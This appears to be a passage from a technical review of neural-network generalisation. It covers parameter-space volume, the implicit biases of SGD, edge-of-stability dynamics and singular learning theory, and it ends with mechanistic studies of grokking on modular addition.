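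Pakman and colleagues present their binary networks as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as models of ordinary training. Gradient descent cannot move a weight that is either +1 or −1, so they trained with a method that keeps a continuous copy of each weight and uses its sign as the weight. Both sides of the comparison therefore differ from standard practice.

Sampled and trained networks can differ even when both generalise perfectly. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise new, noisy examples. Networks sampled from the high-volume region kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, fell to about 75 per cent. If training had sampled from the same distribution over parameters, the two groups would have been equally robust.

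### When width hurts and depth helps

Theorists can settle the question in a simpler model, matrix factorisation, where a network represents a matrix as a product of several others, with or without a nonlinearity between them. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the factors become wider and better as their number grows. They also prove that it generalises worse than gradient descent when the factors are wide.

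A 2 × 2 matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (3, ?) shows where this comes from. If the true matrix has rank one, its second row is a multiple of its first, so the missing entry is 6. Suppose we generate matrices by multiplying random factors and keep only the products that match the three known entries. With two very wide factors, each entry is a sum of many small random terms and the four entries become independent, so the known entries don't help predict the missing one. With many narrow factors, repeated multiplication stretches one direction far more than the other, so the product is nearly rank one and the missing entry tends to be close to 6.

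Depth helps here because the true matrix is simple in the same way as a product of many random matrices. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, extra depth made guess-and-check worse and extra width made little difference. In Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, width usually helped random solutions slightly, and depth had mixed effects. Whether most of the solution set generalises evidently depends on the architecture and the task, so no single theorem about width or depth will settle the question for neural networks in general.

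### The volume around one trained network

Researchers cannot yet count all the solutions for a language model, but they can try to measure the volume around the one that training found. Scherlis and Belrose define a network's local volume as the volume of the region around it in which the outputs stay almost the same. They measure the change in outputs by the average KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. They count only points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region.

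To measure this region, the method picks a random direction and finds the distance r at which it reaches the limit. In n dimensions, the volume is a known constant times the average of rⁿ over all directions. Flat directions can make the plain volume infinite, so the method weights each point by the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. The result is the probability that a random initialisation would already behave like the trained network.

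For Pythia-31M, a small open language model, the estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly picking a particular atom in the observable universe about 4.5 million times in a row.

The true probability is probably much higher, because measuring a region along random directions can greatly underestimate its volume. An ellipsoid that extends 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit how far it extends, so nearly every measurement gives a radius of about 1.41. In a million dimensions, that underestimates the volume by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. Directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes would correct the average, but they are too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

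Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra weight. The squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already records indicate roughly where those directions are. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so a higher estimate is almost always better, but nobody knows how far the best estimates remain from the truth. The Pythia figure is about 39 bits per parameter, although language models usually work well with weights stored in 16 bits each. Either the estimate is still far too low, or training has moved many weights far into the tails of the initial distribution.

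Relative volumes may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters normally, and then a "poisoned" version that they also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but generalised worse, and it ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, at about the same time as its loss on the validation images diverged strongly from its loss on the separate set.

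The measurements also showed that, as the permitted divergence shrank, the local volume of Pythia fell with exponent n/2, as it would in a quadratic bowl with no flat directions. Singular learning theory would lead us to expect a different exponent. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the discrepancy comes from the Gaussian weighting or from using KL divergence instead of the loss.

Even an exact measurement of local volume would test the hypothesis only indirectly. A thousand small regions can have more total volume than one large region, and the probability that training reaches a region depends on the set of starting points that lead there. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring that set directly.

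### Solutions learned from more data

Poisoned networks are an easy comparison because they do badly on test data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared ordinary solutions with better ones. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a solution to the 60-image problem. It scores 97.7 per cent on the test set, whereas a network trained on only those 60 scores 67.5 per cent. Why does training on 60 images never find the better solution?

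Fan and colleagues measured the region around each network in which the loss on the small training set stayed below 0.1, using 500 random directions and scaling the changes to the size of the weights. The networks trained on more data consistently had smaller regions, so the better solutions are sharper and occupy less volume on the small dataset's loss landscape. This contradicts the idea that flatter solutions generalise better, but fits the claim that training prefers large regions. Part of the difference may arise because the network trained on 60 images had lowered its loss on exactly those images, which leaves more room before the loss reaches 0.1.

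As Fan and colleagues added data, nearly all the regions shrank, and those around poorly generalising solutions soon vanished because these solutions did not fit the new examples. The solution that training found then had the largest remaining region. For the MNIST network, the largest radius scaled roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18. A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the radius to about 28 per cent of its original size, which is an enormous loss of volume in a space of many thousand dimensions.

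The pattern did not hold everywhere. When networks learned to separate points on a spiral or do modular arithmetic, the solutions found with large enough training sets sometimes had smaller volumes than those learned from even more data. Fan and colleagues point out that there may be many similar small regions with a large total volume. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one region at a time. During grokking on modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy eventually rose.

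On 60 images, training seems to favour regions with more volume. Solutions in these regions generalise much better than chance but far worse than the best solutions available. A preference for volume can therefore explain both how well trained networks generalise and why they don't generalise better.

### Simplicity bias under another name?

Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalisation. They argue that simplicity bias explains why good solutions occupy a large volume, and that the landscape does not determine which solutions are good.

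The objection is valid against the claim that most of the zero-error volume generalises well. In the tiny network trained on three examples, good solutions filled two-thirds of the solution set if the target was OR and one-third if it was XOR. With a fixed test distribution, however, the claim is definite and can be false, as the theorem on wide matrix factorisation shows. Pakman and colleagues themselves fix a test set to count solutions.

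The objection does not affect the claims about training. Whether SGD ends up in regions in proportion to their volume does not depend on test data, and the architecture's bias towards simple functions does not settle it. An optimiser could favour regions with wide margins even when their volume is small, and Peleg and Hein's results suggest that SGD does something like this with few training examples. Simplicity bias explains which functions are common in parameter space, but explaining what training finds also requires evidence that training favours common functions, and the experiments support that claim only approximately.

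## What the optimiser itself prefers

An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some minimisers more readily than others with the same loss. One can calculate this bias exactly in models with two parameters.

### Where training ends depends on where it starts

With very small steps, gradient descent follows a smooth path known as gradient flow. In model A, this path obeys

da/dt = −2b(ab − 1),  db/dt = −2a(ab − 1).

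Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so a² and b² change at the same rate and a² − b² stays constant. The starting point therefore determines where on the hyperbola training ends. A run from (2, ¼) has a² − b² ≈ 3.94 and ends at about (2.04, 0.49). A run that starts close to the origin has a² − b² close to zero and usually ends near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two flattest solutions.

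The constant comes from the rescaling symmetry. Moving in the direction (a, −b) doesn't change the loss to first order, so the gradient has no component in that direction. The same argument applies to every hidden unit of a ReLU network. The sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights, stays constant under gradient flow. The CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers has 1,536 such constants.

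In model A, the starting point only affects which parameter values training reaches, since they all give the same function. In model B, it also determines which function the model learns, because training keeps a − b at its starting value. A run from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), the solution on the line with the smallest a² + b².

For every linear model f(x) = w·x trained with squared error, gradient descent from w = 0 selects the shortest interpolating solution. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the solution it reaches, w*, is also a weighted sum of those inputs. Any other interpolating solution has the form w* + u, where u is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w*. Its squared length is ‖w*‖² + ‖u‖², which is greater than ‖w*‖². SGD from w = 0 selects the same solution if it converges, because the gradient on a batch is also a weighted sum of inputs.

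Training a classifier with cross-entropy has no end point, since the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues studied linear classifiers that can separate two categories perfectly. They proved in 2018 that, with small enough steps on the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The limiting direction is the same from any starting point.

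The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. If one training example has a score of 10 in favour of its correct label and another has a score of 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient per unit of input. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights. The error in that direction generally shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps can take a million steps.

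All of these results depend on how the model represents its functions. Take a single training input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with target 1. The linear model ax₁ + bx₂, started from zero, ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Now let model C compute

f(x₁, x₂) = α²x₁ + β²x₂,

and train α and β instead. Model C can represent every solution with non-negative coefficients, including (0.2, 0.4). But each parameter now changes in proportion to its own size, and log β changes exactly twice as fast as log α. From α = β = 0.01, gradient flow ends with coefficients of about 0.007 and 0.496, so the model almost ignores x₁. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the linear model outputs 0.2 and model C outputs 0.007. The implicit bias is therefore a joint effect of the optimiser, the starting point and the parameter–function map.

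### What large steps rule out

Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last. On the hyperbola of model A the curvature is 2(a² + b²), so a solution is stable only if a² + b² ≤ 1/η. With η = 0.1, training can't settle at any point where a is larger than about 3.15.

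Finite steps also break the conservation law. In model A, one step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − r², where r = 2η(ab − 1).

This factor is almost 1 close to the hyperbola, but not during a large oscillation. For example, a run with η = 0.1 might start at (4, 0.3), where nearby solutions are too sharp to be stable. The loss climbs from 0.04 to about 33 in five steps, drops to 0.05 on the sixth, and then falls to zero near (0.75, 1.33). Gradient flow from the same start would have ended near (4.00, 0.25). The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 4.7 at the first end point and 32 at the second, although both represent the same function.

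Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, derived the same factor for a product of two weights and proposed a mechanism for deep networks. In their example, an instability rotates the sharpest eigenvector of the Hessian away from the parameter to which the loss is most sensitive. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST and saw its sharpest eigenvectors rotate gradually during each instability. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth before the instability ended, the eigenvectors rotated back. Large learning rates improved generalisation only above the stability threshold, and some of the benefit remained after the rate was later reduced.

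The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes the version published in *Neural Networks* in 2026, and presents the instabilities as leading to flatter regions and better performance. The rotation is well supported, but the explanation of how an instability ends in a real network is still a conjecture. The two-weight model predicts a smooth recovery, but Wang and Roberts observed abrupt ones. In some of their experiments, the amount of rotation predicted generalisation better than sharpness did, so the large steps may be useful for some reason other than flatness.

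### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent, even with small steps, tends to raise the largest eigenvalue until it reaches the threshold of 2/η. The eigenvalue then hovers there while the loss continues to fall, though unevenly. They called this regime the edge of stability.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, reproduces this behaviour with two parameters. Apart from two small extra terms, the loss is

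L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy,

where ε is small. The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley whose curvature is y. The floor slopes gently towards larger y, so training moves into ever sharper parts of the valley. Once y passes 2/η, x flips its sign at every step and grows. But the slope in y is ½x² − ε, so when x² exceeds 2ε, the oscillation pushes y back down. The oscillation then dies away, and y begins to rise again. One of the extra terms damps these cycles. The other keeps x from resting at exactly zero, where nothing would stop y from rising.

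This produces three timescales. If ε is 0.0001, x flips at every step, a cycle takes on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 10,000. Averaging over the flips and cycles gives a smooth path, the central flow. With one direction at the threshold, it obeys

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇λ_max(θ)].

σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while λ_max is below 2/η, and at the threshold it takes whatever value stops λ_max from rising further. Cohen and colleagues introduced this flow in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). The flow predicts long training runs accurately, but they could compute it only for small networks. It is less accurate for very large learning rates and for cross-entropy, and may fail for ReLU networks. Berthier derives it as the limit of gradient descent in very steep valleys. The derivation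 is formal. It does not prove convergence, and it assumes the limiting path stays in the stable region.

The newest account, from November 2026, starts from pairs of consecutive steps. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, use a function that Litman introduced earlier in the year:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η).

Setting the derivative of A with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), which is a gradient descent step. Doing the same for θ′ gives the step back, θ = θ′ − η∇L(θ′). Both conditions hold at a critical point of A, so gradient descent started at θ either stays there (if θ′ = θ) or alternates between θ and θ′.

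In a one-dimensional valley with L = ½λx², call the two points m + δ and m − δ. Half of A is then

½λm² + (½λ − 1/η)δ².

The coefficient of δ² changes sign at λ = 2/η. Regis and Chewi obtain a smooth model, the rod flow, by moving downhill in the midpoint m and uphill in δ, so the oscillation shrinks when λ is below 2/η and grows when λ is above it. The central flow is the rod flow averaged over the self-stabilising cycles. Regis and Chewi also derive both flows for momentum methods and Adam, and both flows tracked real training runs through the onset of the edge of stability. *Edge Flow* (2026) also gives the oscillation its own equation and reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness, which the central flow leaves out.

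The step size thus excludes solutions sharper than 2/η, but full-batch gradient descent doesn't systematically select the flattest solution below that limit. It often moves from flatter regions into sharper ones until it reaches the limit. In model B, the curvature is 4 at every solution, so the limit doesn't favour one function over another.

### Noise that moves training along the solution set

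At an interpolating solution, the gradient on every training example is zero, so SGD stops there however small its batches are. Gradient noise persists if the labels vary or if the network can't fit all the examples.

Suppose the input to model A is always x = 1 and the target is 1 + ξ, where ξ is a new random number at each step with mean zero and variance s². Each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − r², but now r = 2η(ab − 1 − ξ). The average of r² is at least 4η²s², even on the hyperbola, so for small steps and modest noise, a² − b² decays to zero and training drifts to a = b. With η = s = 0.1, a² − b² falls by a factor of e within about 2,500 steps.

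For other networks, SGD with a small step size η behaves approximately as if it minimised the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. The loss is constant on the solution set, so the second term determines the direction of the drift. If the network has one output and is trained with squared error, a label error ξ contributes −2ξg to the gradient, where g is the gradient of the output. The average of ‖g‖² is half the trace of the Hessian, so if the label noise is the same for all examples, reducing the gradient noise also reduces the trace.

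This drift can change the function. In model C, with its training input (1, 2), ‖g‖² is 4α² + 16β², which equals 4 + 8β² on the solution set. Noisy labels therefore push β towards zero. The coefficients drift from (0.007, 0.496), the solution found without label noise, towards (1, 0), so the output comes to depend on the first input instead of the second. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the output rises from 0.007 to about 1, while the average prediction on the training input stays close to the target.

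Less gradient noise does not always mean a flatter solution when a network has several outputs. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved this case for deep linear networks. For two layers, W₂W₁x, the two quantities are, up to constant factors,

gradient noise: tr(Σ)·E‖W₁x‖² + E‖x‖²·tr(W₂ᵀΣW₂),

Hessian trace: k·E‖W₁x‖² + E‖x‖²·tr(W₂ᵀW₂),

where k is the number of outputs, E is the average over inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the label noise. The two are proportional if all outputs have equal, independent noise. SGD then drifts to the flattest solution, as in model A. If one output is much less noisy than the others, large weights leading to it add little gradient noise. Training can enlarge those weights and shrink the ones before them, which makes the solution sharper.

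Suppose a two-layer network learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. If the label noise on one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a Hessian trace 2.3 times the lowest possible value. If the ratio is a hundred, the trace is 18 times the lowest possible value. In experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions as the label noise became more unequal. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening.

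*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate η, because noise stabilises training at a sharpness below 2/η. It also notes that unequal label noise can reverse this tendency, so whether SGD favours flat solutions depends on the data. Xu and colleagues' theorem settles the question only for solutions that give the same outputs on the training inputs, and it does not show which of several different functions will generalise.

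### Attraction to redundant units

Noise can also draw training towards the singular points where units become redundant. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) studies reflections of parameter space that leave the loss unchanged on every example. Swapping two hidden units is one such reflection, and its mirror is the set of parameters where both units have the same weights. At a point on the mirror, the gradient has no component perpendicular to it, because the loss is the same on both sides. Two identical units therefore receive identical updates and stay identical, whether training uses the full dataset or batches.

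Weight decay pulls parameters towards the mirror, because the midpoint between a setting and its reflection is closer to the origin than either of them. The noise in SGD can do the same without weight decay. Near the mirror, a training step multiplies the distance from it by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the batch loss across the mirror. Suppose η is 0.1, and h is 8 for half of the batches and −9 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.5, so full-batch gradient descent multiplies the distance by 1.05 and moves away from the mirror. SGD multiplies it by 0.2 on the first kind of batch and by 1.9 on the second, so one step of each leaves 38 per cent of the distance, and the run collapses onto the mirror.

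In general, the collapse occurs if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, which is more likely with large steps and noisy gradients. Ziyin confirmed the effect in matrix factorisation, where SGD with a large learning rate and no weight decay converged to low-rank matrices. When he removed the symmetry, the effect disappeared. This supports Farrugia-Roberts's suggestion that training may approach settings with redundant units even though these have zero volume. But a mirror can attract SGD even where it consists of saddles with a higher loss than nearby solutions, so the mechanism that simplifies a network can also stop it from fitting the data.

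### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

The argument for treating SGD as Bayesian is that it resembles Langevin dynamics, which samples from the posterior in the long run because its noise is equally strong in every direction. Mandt and colleagues proved an approximate correspondence between SGD and posterior sampling for minima shaped like quadratic bowls, with no flat directions.

Degenerate minima lack that shape. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker extend the argument to them by treating late training as diffusion through a porous material. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time. In their theory it grows as t^(d/(2λ)), where λ is the local learning coefficient and d measures how quickly the runs spread through the volume available to them. They argue that d is at most λ, so the movement is no faster than ordinary diffusion. Within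 a region where λ is roughly constant, the runs settle into a density proportional to

exp(−L/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d),

where ξ is the scale at which one observes the movement. The effective temperature D therefore differs between regions with different learning coefficients. On this account, SGD and the posterior agree only after a correction for how easily training can reach each region.

They tested the correction by training many identical networks to separate two crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of posterior samples, which they approximated with Langevin dynamics. The uncorrected shares differed, but after the correction the KL divergence between them was only 0.009. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had chosen ξ to make the theory match the observed distribution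 of SGD solutions.

The fits to larger networks need similar caution. For three small language models, the measured exponents lay between 0.32 and 0.49, and the power law fitted well. For three image classifiers, the fit was almost perfect, but the exponents were between 0.001 and 0.004. With an exponent of 0.004, a thousand times as many steps increases the distance travelled by less than 3 per cent. Almost any theory of slow movement would fit such a curve, and networks that move so little can't have explored many alternative solutions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also assume large batches, an approximate steady state, and noise that a single number can describe late in training. They acknowledge that label noise may prevent a steady state and that the theory does not fully cover optimisers such as Adam.

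Even true Langevin dynamics can move too slowly between solutions. Suppose a barrier between two solutions raises the average loss by only 0.001. With 50,000 examples, the total loss rises by 50, and the typical time to cross the barrier contains a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Batch noise may be stronger than Langevin noise at the posterior's temperature, which would shorten the wait, but then SGD would be sampling from a different distribution.

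Noise that varies from place to place can also change the outcome when there is no barrier. In model C, the learning coefficient is ½ at every solution. With a broad prior and plenty of data, the posterior spreads over the whole solution set, and the coefficient of x₁ has about a 6 per cent chance of being above 0.99 and the same chance of being below 0.01. SGD with noisy labels drifts to the upper range, while gradient flow from the small starting point goes to the lower one.

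*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes simulations in one and two dimensions that probe the effect of degeneracy directly. Near a critical point of these models, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise vanishes in degenerate directions. The results depended on whether a run had some other direction in which to move:

- From an ordinary minimum, SGD with a large enough learning rate crossed a barrier to a degenerate one, and the share of runs left behind fell exponentially.
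- Along a line of minima with curvature across it, SGD zigzagged towards the most degenerate point, as the posterior would lead one to expect.
- When the line was degenerate in both directions, SGD got stuck on it. The posterior became more concentrated at the most degenerate point as the data grew, but the runs did not follow, although no barrier stood in their way.

Two small networks, trained on targets that are noise with mean zero, show why. In the network abx, whose solution set is the cross, a noisy example still moves b at the point (1, 0), and a² − b² decays until SGD reaches the centre. In the network a²b²x, both derivatives of the output are zero when b = 0, so every example has zero gradient and SGD stays where it is. The higher degeneracy that attracts the posterior can therefore stop SGD from moving. These models are far simpler than real networks, which usually have many directions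 with curvature, but they are counterexamples to any general claim that SGD ends where the posterior concentrates.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) contains a criticism that Lau and colleagues accept. It concerns the link between low learning coefficients and simple functions, so it would remain even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly. In the discussion of that piece, a defender of the theory largely agrees. He separates the question of how a model with surplus parameters can generalise at all from that of why networks do so on natural data, and says that the theory comes close to answering only the first. He lists the gap between SGD and the posterior among the points that even this answer leaves open. Skalse does expect low learning coefficients to go with simplicity in real networks.

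### Learning in stages

The theory may have more to offer on the order in which a network learns. Deep linear networks are the clearest case. In model A with target kx and a = b, the product p = ab obeys

dp/dt = 4p(k − p).

This is the logistic equation, in which p grows exponentially while it is small and levels off as it approaches k. As Levine explains, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that suitable starting weights split the training of a two-layer linear network into independent equations of this form. Each equation describes one pattern that links inputs to outputs, and k is the pattern's strength, a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.

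Suppose two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.000001. The first is half learned at t = 1.24 and the second at t = 3.45. The squared error begins at 10, drops to 1, stays there for a while and then drops to 0. On the plateau, the network is near a saddle. The weights for the second pattern are almost zero, so their gradients are too, although the loss could still fall. If training stops there, the network has learned the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one. Smaller starting products lengthen the plateau, but only logarithmically.

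The posterior also moves in stages toward more accurate and less degenerate solutions as the number of examples grows. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) asked whether these stages match those of training. Their network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and then reconstruct all six. It assigns each input a direction in the plane. At one critical point of the loss, five of the directions form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. At another, all six form a hexagon.

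| Configuration | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The free energy predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In samples from the posterior, Chen and colleagues found the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, levelling off at the values for the known critical points, and the estimated learning coefficient rose as the loss fell. Some runs passed from four-sided configurations to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias. But they never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior puts more probability near the hexagon at that sample size. The two regions may be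 too far apart, or a barrier may separate them.

They conclude that the two kinds of transition are not necessarily related. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from one configuration to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. The hypothesis allows for many Bayesian transitions that training never makes, so even if it is true, it does not predict where training will end.

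### What a bridge theorem would have to prove

For two regions A and B of parameter space, the free-energy expansion gives the posterior odds as

log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + c,

where L is the lowest loss in each region, λ is its learning coefficient, and c collects the smaller terms. A theorem connecting this to SGD would have to specify an effective sample size n*, calculated from the step size, batch size and number of steps. It would then have to show that the odds of a run ending in A or B follow the same formula with n* in place of n.

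The theorem would have to hold for SGD's actual noise, from the usual random starting points, and within a feasible number of steps. It would also need conditions that exclude the sticky line and the missing move from pentagon to hexagon. In model C the loss and λ are the same everywhere on the solution set, so in the formula only c can favour one solution over another, and the theorem would have to include the drift caused by label noise.

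Its error would also have to be smaller than the differences it predicts, which is hard to achieve even for Bayesian learning. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in networks with many parameters, the asymptotic formula's error at realistic amounts of data may be exponentially large in the number of parameters.

Levine proposes starting with the deep linear network, where one can write down both the training path and the learning coefficients. The task is to prove or refute that a measure of complexity rises at each plateau as the loss falls. The local learning coefficient can't serve as this measure without modification, because its definition requires a minimum and the plateaus lie near saddles. Some parameters near a saddle have lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of parameters whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as ε does.

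Levine mentions one candidate measure, which counts only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's and takes the exponent with which their volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. At a saddle this exponent cannot exceed 1, because a surface where the loss equals the saddle's separates the points with higher loss from those with lower loss, and a thin layer around that surface has a volume at least proportional to ε. In the two-matrix network of width 100 with a target of rank 10, the candidate would stay at or below 1 on every plateau and jump to 3,987.5 at the final solution. A measure that rises step by step would have to treat the descending directions differently.

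## Small tasks in which the competing solutions are known

One can solve deep linear networks analytically, but they learn only linear functions. A nonlinear network can learn modular addition either by memorising the training examples or by finding the rule, and researchers have reverse-engineered enough of these networks to know how they implement the rule.

### Memorising a table or finding its rule

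Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. A twelve-hour clock does this with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on the task with p = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For each remaining pair, all 113 possible answers are consistent with the training data, so more than 10^18,000 complete tables of answers fit the data, and only one of them is correct.

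The main network had one layer of attention followed by 512 ReLU units. It soon fitted every training pair, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Han and colleagues also studied this delay, which is called grokking.

By inspecting the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It treats numbers as angles:

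1. For a few frequencies k, the network turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. This places every number on a circle.
2. The attention and ReLU layers combine these values into cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
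4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer's score would be only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer's (1 versus 0.998). The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

These five waves account for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of them raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

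Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to trace its growth, and found that the sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. They measured the loss using only the five frequencies, and also the training loss without them. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the training loss without the frequencies rose because the network was coming to rely on the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the network lost what remained of the memorised answers.

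Weight decay drove much of this change. Both solutions can fit the training pairs, but the Fourier solution does so with smaller weights, so the penalty on large weights favours it. The two solutions therefore differed on the full training objective, even though they fit the data equally well. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise, and without any regularisation they never did. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together, with no delay.

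### Clocks and pizzas

The second step of the algorithm multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this, but a ReLU layer cannot multiply directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with p = 59 and with constant attention weights in place of learned ones. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but by a different method. Zhong and colleagues call the original algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

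The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b. For a frequency w, this midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify the line, which amounts to finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The scores for an answer c are

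clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because it makes some different sums indistinguishable on a single circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three circles together gave 91.4 per cent.

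The two algorithms can produce the same addition table, but examining the network's internals can distinguish them. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between a and b. Making the same small change to the embedding of either a or b also affects the scores in almost the same way. The average similarity of these effects was 99 per cent in a typical pizza network and 33 per cent in a typical clock network.

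Zhong and colleagues used these measures to classify many networks whose attention ranged from constant to fully learned. Networks with little learned attention mostly implemented the pizza algorithm, while those with more implemented the clock. The transition was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, using different circles for each. The algorithm a network learned therefore depended heavily on its architecture, even though the training data stayed the same.

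These two algorithms describe only a minority of the successful networks. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100 per cent validation accuracy, 34.31 per cent passed a strict test for circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse.

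### The random seed and the choice of frequencies

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier algorithm to other finite groups. A group is a set of operations that can be performed in sequence, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The networks received two operations and had to name the single operation that has the same effect as performing both in sequence.

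The general algorithm assigns a matrix to each operation, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which combine to form all the others. For modular addition, the nontrivial irreducible representations are rotations, one for each frequency, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of the general one.

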